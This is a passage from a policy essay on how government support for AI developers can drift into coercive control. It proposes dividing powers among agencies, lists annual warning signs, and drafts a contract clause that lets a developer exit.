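Dividing the powers among several agencies is the most direct protection against a faction. One agency could provide the threat warnings, another could test models, and a third could decide whom to exclude from government business. Developers already complain about dealing with too many agencies, so they would still need a single contact for daily work, but that contact shouldn't have the power to punish them. A president can still direct all the agencies at once, so this safeguard also depends on Congress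 and the courts.

### Signs that a subsidy has become control

A package can drift without anybody amending it. The developer, the agency's inspector general or a congressional committee could check for these signs once a year:

- Officials make important requests by telephone, or can't name the clause behind them.
- New duties arrive without any new support.
- Warnings or clearances slow down after the developer refuses something outside the agreement or criticizes the government.
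- Leaving would take longer than it did a year ago.
- Some developers get exceptions that others can't, and nobody publishes the reasons.
- One official has gained a second or third power over the same company.

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. Clearances may slow because of a backlog, and an agency may give fewer warnings because it has learned of fewer threats. Comparing a developer with others helps identify these cases, since a backlog should delay everyone. But the comparison is difficult for outsiders, who can't see the White House's testing framework or its rules for choosing trusted partners.

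The parties can give the annual check some force by attaching the scorecard to the agreement:

"An assessor whom both parties accept shall score this agreement every year. If any score has risen since signing without both parties' written consent, the developer may leave without repayment, and the agency shall continue the support until the weights are safely elsewhere."
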